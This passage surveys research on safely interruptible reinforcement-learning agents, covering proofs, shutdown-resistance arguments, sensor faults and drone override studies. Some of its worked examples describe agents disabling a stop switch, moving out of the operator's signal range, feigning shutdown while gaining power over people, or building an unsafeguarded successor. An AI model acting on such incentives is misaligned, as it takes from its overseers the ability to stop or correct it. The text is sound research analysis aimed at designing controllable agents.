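For an interrupted agent, exploration works only if the operator's requests fail for a whole stretch. If each request fails with probability 1/log t, the chance that they fail for k steps in a row is about 1/(log t)ᵏ. The product of this and the 1/t chance of starting a burst has a finite sum over time for any k above 1, so the agent might complete such stretches only finitely often. With the original bursts, Orseau and Armstrong would have needed θ = 1 − 1/log(log t). Under that schedule, 38% of requests still fail at step 1,000,000, and 25% fail at step 10²².

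Their first change is to start bursts with probability √(t + 1) − √t, which is about 1/(2√t). This allows

θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1)

which is almost the same as the time-based schedule from Proposition 11, with the same cap at the start and the same failure rate of about 7% at step 1,000,000. The price is more random behaviour. In its first million steps, the original agent spends roughly 100 steps exploring, and the modified one roughly 12,000.

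The second change is that the agent picks a new model only after an exploration step. Until then, it keeps following the policy for its current model, even if an observation has contradicted that model. At step 1,000,000, the average wait for the next burst of exploration is about 2,000 steps. Orseau and Armstrong made this change to simplify one proof and expected the theorem to hold without it.

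### The proof of Theorem 18

With this schedule for θ, the modified agent is weakly safely interruptible in the class of all computable deterministic environments (Theorem 18). The same schedule works for every operator, although the definition allows a different θ for each.

Write L for the agent's base policy, π* for the optimal policy in the true environment, and π̄ for the optimal policy in the model on which the agent finally settles. The proof splits the shortfall into two parts, both measured along the interrupted history:

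[V(INT(L), π*) − V(INT(L), π̄)] + [V(INT(L), π̄) − V(INT(L), L)]

The first part is the loss from a wrong model, and the second is the loss from random exploration. The average of each has to go to zero.

Both halves use the *approximation lemma*. When rewards are between 0 and 1, those more than k steps ahead add at most γᵏ/(1 − γ) to a policy's value. So if two policies produce the same history for long enough, their values are nearly equal. For γ = 0.9, 51 steps are enough to bring the values within 0.05 of each other.

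The second part follows from counting the steps at which L and π̄ differ noticeably in value. Once the agent has settled on its model, this happens only during a burst or shortly before one. At step 1,000,000, with the tolerance just given, that is about 3% of steps, and the share shrinks towards zero. Future interruptions don't matter, because the definition evaluates L without them. The published proof shows that the share is probably small at any given late step, but this does not directly imply its conclusion that the share converges to zero with probability 1. Applying the same bound at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, as Lattimore and Hutter did in their original proof, closes this gap.

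For the first part, suppose that π̄ falls short of π* by more than some ε on a fraction of steps that does not tend to zero. The *separation lemma* states that following one of the two policies from any such step will contradict the model within a limited time. There are two cases.

- The model may overestimate π̄ by more than ε/2. Following π̄ then brings less reward than the model predicts.
- Otherwise, the model must underestimate π*. It considers π̄ the best policy, so it values π* no higher than π̄, and π̄ is worth much less than π* really earns. Following π* then brings more reward than the model predicts.

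An example of the second case is a robot that wrongly believes the warehouse door is locked. Its model correctly assigns sorting a value of 6 and assigns no other option a higher value, but going out is actually worth 9.

The agent can follow the right policy by pure chance. Let τ be the number of steps the lemma requires, and m the number of actions. Starting at step t, the agent has to begin a burst, escape interruption τ times, and pick the right action τ times. The chance of all this is at least about

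1/(2√t) × (1/log t)^τ × (1/m)^τ

Since τ is fixed and any fixed power of log t eventually stays below t^(1/4), the chance eventually stays above a constant times 1/t^(3/4). Its sum over a share of steps that does not shrink to zero is therefore infinite. By the extended Borel–Cantelli lemma, the agent completes such a burst infinitely often with probability 1. But a single burst would have eliminated the model, which contradicts the assumption that the agent had settled on it. So π̄ cannot keep falling short, and the first part also averages to zero.

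### How long this could take

The constants in this proof are enormous. Suppose an error in the model lowers the agent's value by 1% of the highest possible value, which is 0.1 out of 10 for γ = 0.9. The next table shows how many steps of the right behaviour may be needed to expose the error, and when bursts first last that long.

| Discount factor | Steps needed to rule out the model | Step at which bursts reach that length |
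|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | about 3,000 |
| 0.9 | 51 | about 10²² |
| 0.99 | 528 | about 10²²⁹ |

At a billion steps per second, 10²² steps would take more than 300,000 years.

The length of the bursts is the easier problem to fix. The proof still works if every burst lasts ten times as long, and bursts then reach 51 steps after about 160 steps. The larger obstacle is the low probability that the agent takes the right actions throughout a burst. Suppose an agent has two actions and only one sequence of 51 actions exposes the error. Without an operator, the expected number of successes reaches one after about 5 × 10³⁰ steps. With an operator who requests an interruption at every step, it takes about 10³²³ steps.

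These are worst cases. The lemma's bound for refuting the locked-door model in the warehouse is 19 steps, but a robot that goes out and carries one box refutes it in two. Still, the theorem guarantees nothing better than the worst case, so it shows what is possible in principle but gives no useful rate of learning.

### Does this refute the argument that a superintelligence would resist shutdown?

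Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had argued that a superintelligent agent may resist being switched off, because shutdown lowers its expected reward. Orseau and Armstrong concluded from Theorem 18 that their agent is a counterexample. It learns to behave optimally in every computable deterministic environment, yet, they wrote, it will not try to stop an operator from repeatedly forcing it to follow a worse policy.

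The expectation that capable agents will resist shutdown is still common. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to halt AI agents, treats such resistance as a predicted property of strongly goal-directed systems, because continuing to operate is useful for almost any goal. The agent described here is a counterexample to the broadest form of this claim, that great ability to achieve goals is enough by itself to produce resistance. It eventually plans very well, but it evaluates each plan as though its own choices will always take effect, so it assigns no benefit to disabling the switch.

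Omohundro and Bostrom's argument, however, is about agents that correctly foresee what they would lose by being shut down. Orseau and Armstrong's agent plans for a future without interruptions, no matter how often the operator interrupts it. An equally capable agent that took interruptions into account would converge to the int-optimal policy, which avoids them. The theorem therefore shows that a capable agent need not resist interruption, but it doesn't show this for an agent that accurately pursues reward. A designer has to deliberately make the agent ignore future interruptions when it plans.

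"Will not try" is also stronger than what the theorem proves. Weak optimality permits infinitely many suboptimal actions as long as they become rarer, and the agent's random bursts will eventually include pressing any button within reach. The definition also compares only values, so if disabling the switch had no effect on value, an agent that disabled it would satisfy the definition, just as one that left it alone would.

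One drawback of an agent that never expects interruptions is that it does not prepare for them. For example, a robot that is stopped every night at 2 a.m. would not put down what it is carrying at 1:59. For this reason, Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

Ebtekar and Cohen raise a subtler problem with agents that plan as if the button did nothing. Such an agent may still learn that people expect the button to work and would scrap a machine that ignored it. It then has a reason to "play dead" when someone presses the button. Because playing dead reduces its reward, the agent also has a reason to persuade people or gain power over them so that it no longer has to. The interruption mechanism would still work in this case, but the agent would be responding to what people do when they believe the mechanism has failed.

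*On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes the more general objection that fixes of this kind may work for AI below human level but are unlikely to scale to superintelligence. Theorem 18 partly answers this objection, because the agent's learning does scale, at least in the limit. But the theorem assumes that the part of the agent that carries out interruptions stays intact while the rest becomes arbitrarily capable, and this assumption becomes harder to defend as the agent's capability grows.

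### Environments with real randomness

The agent drops a model at the first wrong prediction, which works only if models make definite predictions. A model of a fair coin allows every sequence of heads and tails, so no observation contradicts it outright. Lattimore and Hutter left random environments as an open problem in 2011.

Later agents for random environments weigh models by probability instead. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that draws a model at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that model long enough to cover most of the discounted future, and then draws again. Its expected shortfall goes to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable random environments and is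 "limit computable", meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses at each action that eventually settles on the right one, though the program cannot detect when this has happened.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter's agent, Inq, achieves strong optimality, which Leike and Hutter had listed as impossible. The impossibility proof covers only deterministic policies. A deterministic agent either stops exploring or keeps taking a full exploratory detour now and then, and each detour sacrifices reward. A randomized agent can explore infinitely often while the probability of exploring at any given step goes to zero. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and its exploratory expeditions can be of any length. With a suitable prior, there is only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of exploring goes to zero.

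These papers concern agents that nobody interrupts. Inq might keep a weak guarantee even if it were interrupted. If 1 − θ is 1/log t, an expedition of m steps has about a 1/(log t)ᵐ chance of avoiding interruption. Because the total to be learned is finite, the number of steps at which such an expedition is still expected to yield a given amount of information could grow only about as fast as (log t)ᵐ, which is a vanishing share of all steps. This argument would still need a full proof.

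An agent that succeeds in general environments may not keep succeeding when an operator interrupts it. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) present AIQI, an agent with no model of its environment. It predicts its own future reward for each available action from the history so far and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. When AIQI generates its own history, its shortfall eventually stays below any tolerance chosen in advance, provided its predictor can represent the truth. But Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail permanently when another policy generates the history, because it then learns which actions are best for an agent that will keep following that policy.

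Interruptions mix another policy into the history, so an interrupted AIQI should go wrong in the same way as Sarsa. Hutter proved in 2002, however, that if any policy can learn to act optimally from a history that another policy generates, AIXI can too. Idealised agents therefore differ as Q-learning and Sarsa do, depending on whether they learn what actions lead to or how well they themselves usually do.

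### Agents that try everything

Asymptotic optimality may not be desirable in an environment with traps. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent makes every conceivable event either happen or become permanently out of reach. Such an agent is therefore either destroyed or left permanently unable to destroy itself. They call the agent "incapacitated" in the second case, because an advanced agent in the real world that cannot even destroy itself has lost most of its ability to act.

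Their proof assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning no way to get nearly maximal reward forever. Suppose an agent tried some course of action 1,000 times and then never again. Some computable environment looks exactly the same up to that point, but in it the next try leads to heaven. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so it would fail in the second one. An agent that is optimal in all such environments therefore has to keep trying. If each try carries a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 1,000 tries is about 1 in 23,000, and it goes to zero as the tries continue. For weakly optimal agents, they prove a similar result about events that stay within reach on a share of steps that does not shrink to zero.

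The agent of Theorem 18 behaves this way by construction. The calculation showing that it will eventually refute a false model also shows that it will carry out every finite sequence of actions infinitely often, even if the operator tries to interrupt every step. Suppose it has four actions, and a certain sequence of three would destroy it. Under constant interruption, the expected number of times it carries out that sequence is about 0.1 in the first million steps and about 3 in the first ten billion. Short fatal sequences therefore occur far sooner than the 51-step sequences from which it might learn something. Cohen and colleagues consider AIXI's tendency to stop exploring reasonable given this risk.

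### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent gives up asymptotic optimality. It is a version of AIXI that leaves exploration to one or more trusted mentors, who may be people or other policies. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a very bad reward of −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has much more to lose than to gain from trying anything new. Whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action. Mentors also take over for a while at random times so that the agent can learn from them. With γ = 0.9, the probability that such a takeover begins at step 1,000,000 is 1%, and it would last about 23 steps.

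Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor on only about T^(2/3) of the first T steps. They also prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own optimising policy never brings about a given kind of event before a mentor has done so. The required L doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event, so a smaller L is enough for catastrophes that are simple to describe. Their bound on the number of safety takeovers also grows in proportion to L, and is about 700 × L steps if the true environment has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and γ is 0.9.

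Like Orseau and Armstrong's agent, the Golden Handcuffs agent plans as if nobody would ever take over from it, but the two designs are otherwise nearly opposite. In Theorem 18, an outside operator decides when to interrupt, the interruption policy may be arbitrarily bad, and requests take effect more and more reliably. The agent must learn to match the best possible policy, so it has to explore dangerous actions whenever a request fails. With Golden Handcuffs, the agent's own loss of confidence triggers the override, the mentors have to be safe, and takeovers become rarer over time. The agent only has to match its mentors, and it can handle random environments.

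Ebtekar and Cohen expect their design to be more robust because its internal trigger lets a mentor step in and shut the agent down when something unforeseen happens. But the agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it may pass up harmless achievements that no mentor could have managed. The agent is also uncomputable. It might build a successor without this safeguard, and a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

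## Interruptions that act through the environment, the sensors or the agent's memory

In the theorems, an interruption changes only which action the agent executes. Orseau and Armstrong note in a remark on their definition that the initiation function I and the interruption probability θ describe what the agent does once someone has pressed the button or a digitally signed message has arrived, not how likely a person is to press the button. Many real interruptions also move the agent or disturb its memory, and some never reach the agent because a sensor has failed.

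### Where the agent ends and the environment begins

In this framework, an override counts as part of the agent if it changes which action the robot executes without changing what any action does. A separate chip that intercepts the robot's commands and sends "go inside" to the motors meets this condition, even if it is outside the robot's casing and learning program. A person who picks the robot up and takes it indoors while it is trying to carry a box changes the result of that action, and Q-learning learns the new result just as it would learn that a door is locked.

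Because of this difference, the warehouse robot does best by disabling the switch when the shutdown is part of the environment, but not when the operator's signal forces the action "go inside". In the second case, Q-learning assigns a value of 9 to going out, and disabling the switch only wastes a step.

A designer can sometimes make a physical interruption harmless by changing what the learner records. Taking the robot indoors has the same result as its own action "go inside", so the learner can record that action instead of "carry a box", and the estimate for carrying a box stays at 10. This doesn't work if the robot ends up somewhere it could not have reached in one step, as when a technician returns a test rover to the start of the course. The learner can then skip the update for that step. El Mhamdi and colleagues' result on deleted steps implies that skipping causes no bias if the technician's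 decision did not depend on where the rover's last action was leading.

Combining a signal with a physical backup can undo the guarantee. Suppose the operator sends a signal whenever it rains and, if the signal fails, walks out and carries the robot in. With θ fixed at 0.9, the operator picks the robot up in one of every eleven attempted deliveries, or about 9%. Staying indoors becomes better only at 21%, so a Q-learner still goes out. It would stay in if more than about 26% of the signals failed.

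If the robot has a rain sensor, "outside in the rain" becomes a separate state. Every delivery the robot attempts in that state ends with the operator carrying it in. The learner finds this out after only a few failed signals, and making failures rarer does not change the value it learns. Being outside is again worth about 5.8 on average and going out about 5.2, so the robot stays indoors even as θ approaches 1.

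When several agents share an environment, interrupting one changes the environment for the others. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose a little for driving too close together. Adam often takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but he does not dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car can therefore learn to follow closely so that Adam stops braking, even though Adam's controls still work. Running a safely interruptible learner in each car separately does not prevent this, because Bob's car learns about Adam's braking in the same way it learns about the road.

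Even with one car, the framework does not cover the operator's willingness to interrupt, because θ describes only what happens after the operator has decided to act. Åslund and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make a driver less likely to intervene by changing the car's playlist to music that encourages speeding.

### The "big red button"

Much of the press coverage in 2016 presented the paper as a way to switch off dangerous machines. The BBC's *Google developing kill switch for AI* reported that DeepMind and Oxford were developing a "kill switch", but also explained, more accurately, that the aim was to keep machines from learning to override human input. Newsweek described a framework for preventing advanced machines from ignoring commands to turn off. The agents in the paper ignore some of those commands by design, because θ has to start below 1 for them to explore under every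 possible operator.

Orseau and Armstrong themselves used the phrase "big red button" in their abstract. El Mhamdi and colleagues later called it a misleading description of the work. They wrote that installing a kill switch is not a technical challenge, and that the difficulty is training an agent that does not learn to avoid its use.

That correction is fair for a warehouse robot. With more capable agents, the switch can be hard to protect, so the policy definition of interruptibility quoted earlier also requires that the agent cannot tamper with the stopping mechanism. Developers can try to meet this requirement by placing the override outside the agent's decision-making and giving it privileges the agent lacks. Such an override also fits the theorems if it works by replacing the agent's actions.

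Safe interruptibility removes an agent's incentive to disable the switch but gives it no incentive to keep the switch working. Suppose the robot can earn 1.05 per box instead of 1 by working in a passage behind a steel wall, where the operator's signal cannot reach it. Working there is worth 10.5, compared with 10 in the open, so a Q-learner moves into the passage. It goes there for the higher reward, not to escape the operator, but the operator can no longer stop it. To prevent this, the designer has to extend the signal, block the passage, or make the reward depend on staying within range.

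### When the operator sees more than the agent

Q-learning can also go wrong when the interruption works as the theorems require. Their proofs assume that the result of an action depends only on the agent's state and the action. If the operator reacts to something that affects the result but that the agent cannot sense, the interruptions filter the agent's experience.

Suppose half of all outdoor steps are icy, and the robot breaks any box it tries to carry over ice, for a reward of −1. Without an operator, deliveries would have an average reward of zero, so the robot should stay inside and sort. But the operator can see the ice, which the robot cannot, and signals the robot to go inside whenever there is ice.

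With θ fixed at 0.9, ten out of eleven deliveries that the robot attempts are on dry ground. The attempted deliveries earn about 0.82 on average, so the learner estimates that carrying is worth 8.2 and going out 7.4. As θ approaches 1, these estimates rise to 10 and 9. If the operator then leaves, the robot goes out and breaks a box on half its trips. The learner recorded every executed action correctly, used the right formula, and had a separate table entry for every state it could distinguish.

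Here the interruptions make a dangerous job look safe, which is the opposite of the rain example, where a good job looked bad. A sensor that detects ice would solve the problem, because icy ground would then be a separate state with its own values. Operators often have information that the agent lacks. Conrad and colleagues point out that a drone's remote pilot may know about planned flights or airspace restrictions that the drone's own system has not received.

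### A danger the operator cannot reach

Åslund and colleagues consider an agent whose sensors work while it learns and fail later. Their example has three states, and the operator can interrupt the agent only in y. Take the moves to be as follows:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | a | 15 | y |
| x | b | −1 | x |
| y | a | 0.1 | z |
| y | b | 0.1 | x |
| z | a | −30 | z |
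| z | b | 16 | y |

The best plan is to alternate between y and z, taking a in y and b in z. This earns 16.1 every two steps, compared with 15.1 for alternating between y and x. Suppose a fault makes z look like y. When the agent reaches z, it takes a, because that is the best action in y. It loses 30, stays in z, still sees y, and takes a again. The operator cannot intervene, because the agent is not really in y.

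The theorems allow states without interruptions, since the initiation function can be 0 there. However, they assume that the agent always knows its true state, so they don't cover cases where it doesn't.

Åslund and colleagues propose never letting the agent become fully greedy, so that it keeps some chance of taking the action that gets it out. The trade-off is that an agent that sometimes acts at random cannot always follow the optimal policy. They argue that earlier work on safe interruptibility required optimal behaviour in the limit and so implicitly left the agent no chance of escape.

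The next table shows the trade-off for an ε-greedy agent with two actions in each state. It applies when the operator does not interrupt, the agent accounts for its own random moves when it values actions, and the agent has stopped updating those values by the time of the fault.

| ε | Preferred action in y | Average reward per step, sensors working | Average time to leave z after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
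| 0 | a, towards z | 8.05 | Never leaves |
| 0.05 | a, towards z | About 7.6 | 40 steps |
| 0.1 | b, towards x | About 7.3 | About 1 step |

The preferred route changes when ε exceeds 1/15 (about 6.7%), whatever the discount factor. Above that level, random moves in z lower the expected return enough that the agent does better to go through x. It then rarely enters z, and if it does so after the fault, its usual action for y happens to lead out. This change requires a learner whose targets account for its own random moves, such as Safe Sarsa or the version of Q-learning that Åslund and colleagues analyse. Ordinary Q-learning ignores those moves, so with ε at 0.1 it would keep heading for z and take 20 steps on average to leave.

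Even without the remedy, an agent that still explores a little or still learns eventually gets out of z. Under the visit-based schedule from Proposition 11, with c = 1 and a million earlier visits to y, ε is 0.001 and the agent leaves z after about 2,000 steps on average. The repeated losses also lower its estimate for a. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 1/n, an agent that had already updated that estimate 10,000 times changes its preference after about 250 steps in z. In both cases, an agent with more experience takes longer to get out, and it loses 30 on nearly every step until then.

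If someone caused the fault deliberately, the way the agent distributes its random actions also matters. If it only chooses between its two highest-ranked actions, an attacker can prepare for both. Åslund and colleagues therefore prefer to spread the remaining probability evenly over many actions. But the agent will then sometimes take a disastrous action, such as driving off a cliff, so they exclude the lowest-ranked actions, which requires knowing how many are unsafe. They also propose an alternative rule that gives very bad actions a negligible probability.

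Both rules depend on the agent's estimates for the state it believes it is in. After the fault, the agent in z uses its ranking for y, which puts the harmful action first. Each state in the example has only two actions, so excluding the lower-ranked one everywhere would make the agent fully greedy again and remove its way out. The exclusion therefore has to apply only in states with an unsafe action. Åslund and colleagues prove that learning converges and that the agent avoids unsafe actions in the limit, but their proof applies only as long as the fault has not occurred.

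### Agents that carry memory across an interruption

An agent with a lookup table chooses each action based on its current state. An interruption can change which state the agent is in but, once learning has finished, not what the agent does in that state. An agent that cannot observe the whole state needs some memory of its past observations, and an interruption can affect that memory.

The simulated drone in Conrad and colleagues' study has such a memory. It flies at constant speed across a 20-by-20-metre area among ten other aircraft. It detects at most the three nearest aircraft, its information about them is often out of date or missing, and it sees its destination for only five of every 45 steps. A control network without memory reached the destination in about 10% of flights, even with three other aircraft. A recurrent network, which updates a set of internal numbers at every step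 and uses them as memory, learned the task with all ten.

The researchers flew each test twice from the same starting conditions with the same random seed. In one flight, the network was in control throughout. In the other, a supervisor took over, typically for 10 or 20 steps of a tenth of a second each, then handed control back. The main tests used four kinds of supervisor, two starting times and two durations, with 500 pairs of flights each. To avoid blaming the network for a supervisor's mistakes, they excluded pairs with a collision during the override or within 15 steps after it.

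A mission counted as lost if the interrupted flight failed and the uninterrupted one succeeded. When the supervisor held the drone's heading, as might happen when the radio link drops, 18–20% of missions were lost after 10 steps and 23% after 20. When a hostile supervisor steered the drone away from the goal and towards other aircraft, 25% and 30% were lost. Any small change of course will make some flights fail that would have succeeded, and make others succeed that would have failed. This measure counts only the new failures, so it overstates the net harm, and comparisons between conditions are more informative than the percentages.

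One such comparison concerns how the interruptions are spread out:

| Overrides | Total steps overridden | Missions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Four of 5 steps | 20 | About 30% |
| Two of 10 steps | 20 | About 37% |
| One of 20 steps | 20 | About 48% |
| Three of 10 steps | 30 | About 35% |

The length of the longest unbroken override mattered more than the total time under override. Conrad and colleagues suggest that short periods of normal control let the memory recover.

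An override changes both the drone's position and its memory, so either could explain the failures. To separate the two effects, the researchers took an interrupted drone's memory at the moment the drone regained control and put it into the matching uninterrupted drone, without changing that drone's position or current observation. This alone raised the later collision rate by 4.6%. The changed memory therefore causes some of the failures, although the change of position also contributes.

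The effect of the altered memory can last. When the researchers fed both drones' networks identical observations after the override, the difference between their memories kept shrinking. It shrank much more slowly in real flights, because the altered memory leads to different steering and so to different observations, which alter the memory again.

Simple remedies did not work. Resetting the memory when the drone regained control made collisions more likely, because it also erased useful information. Freezing or hiding the drone's observations during the override did not reliably help.

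The designs that worked give the network two extra inputs, the action it last proposed and a flag showing whether a supervisor replaced that action. One design feeds these into the same memory as all other inputs, another keeps a separate memory for them, and the third uses them to adjust the observations before the observations enter the memory. Collisions after an override fell from 15% with the standard network to 4–6% with these designs, and lost missions fell from 23% to 7–14%. In a small trial with one human operator and 40 interrupted flights per design, lost missions fell from about 65% to 21–25%.

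The separate memory was less reliable. When a supervisor took over every time another aircraft came too close, the agent with a separate memory lost roughly 47% of its missions, about as many as the standard network. Feeding everything into one memory cut the losses to about 24%. All of these results come from a simplified two-dimensional simulation, and Conrad and colleagues call for more training runs to confirm them.

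The Q-learning and Safe Sarsa theorems assume that the agent observes the full state, and the study drops this assumption. It also tests networks that have finished learning, and every override takes effect. Its results therefore do not contradict the theorems. Orseau and Armstrong's general definition allows for memory because it compares policies after any history, but an override can leave a trained network with a history unlike most of those it was trained on.

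The network in this study received a flag marking interruptions, but it had little opportunity to learn to avoid them because the overrides during training began at random times, whatever the drone was doing. If they had begun whenever the drone came close to another aircraft, the training method would have included the reward lost through them in its value estimates, and the drone could have learned to stay away from situations that trigger them. That might be desirable for a drone, since those situations are dangerous anyway.

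### Interruptions the agent knows about in advance

The drones received no warning before a supervisor took over. When an interruption is scheduled or announced, the operator wants the agent to prepare for it as well as accept it. Orseau and Armstrong left this case open, and making the agent indifferent to interruption does not solve it.

Suppose each step lasts a minute, and at 1:59 the robot is holding a crate of glass. At 2:00 a signal will force the robot to power down for an hour, and if it is still holding the crate, it will drop the crate and receive a reward of −20. At 1:59 it can keep working for a reward of 1 or put the crate down for no reward. A Q-learner estimates a return of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 from continuing to work and 0.9 × 10 = 9 from putting the crate down, so it keeps working.

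More experience will not change this. The Q-learner learns exactly how bad it is to power down while holding a crate, and stores that in the entry for powering down. But its target for the 1:59 step uses the value of the best action at 2:00, which is to keep working, so the −20 never affects the decision at 1:59.

An agent that expects the interruption has a reason to prepare for it, but also a reason to resist it. With γ = 0.9, rewards after an hour's pause are worth almost nothing at 2:00, so continuing to work is worth 1 − 0.9 × 20 = −17, while putting the crate down is worth about 0. But if the robot can use the same step to disable the switch, it can keep working all night, which is worth 9.

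Compensation, the approach that came before safe interruptibility, can separate the two if the designer includes the cost of preparing. Suppose the robot receives 10 at 2:00 to make up for the lost work, but nothing for the broken glass:

| Action at 1:59 | No compensation | 10 for the lost work | Also 1 for putting the crate down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | −17 | −8 | −8 |
| Put the crate down | 0 | 9 | 10 |
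| Disable the switch | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the robot is compensated only for the lost work, disabling the switch is as good as preparing, and any quicker way of disabling it would be better. The robot strictly prefers to prepare only when it is also compensated for the reward it gives up by preparing.

The designer can also keep Q-learning and the forced action but make the preparation part of the task. The robot gets a reward of −20 for holding a crate at 2:00, whether or not it powers down, and it needs a clock to learn this. Working on is then worth 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 20) = −8, putting the crate down is worth 9, and disabling the switch is worth −9, because the penalty still applies. The robot therefore puts the crate down and leaves the switch alone. However, it makes only the preparations that the designer thought of, while an agent that expected to be off for an hour might find others.

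When interruptions are announced, the robot receives the warning through its sensors and can learn to avoid it. If the penalty applies only after a warning, the robot gives up the reward of 1 to prepare each time it is warned. A Q-learner treats a warning as part of its environment, like rain or a locked door, and can learn to stay where warnings do not reach it. Giving the robot extra reward for preparing removes that incentive, but only if the extra reward equals the reward it gave up. If the extra reward is too high, the robot will learn to seek out warnings.
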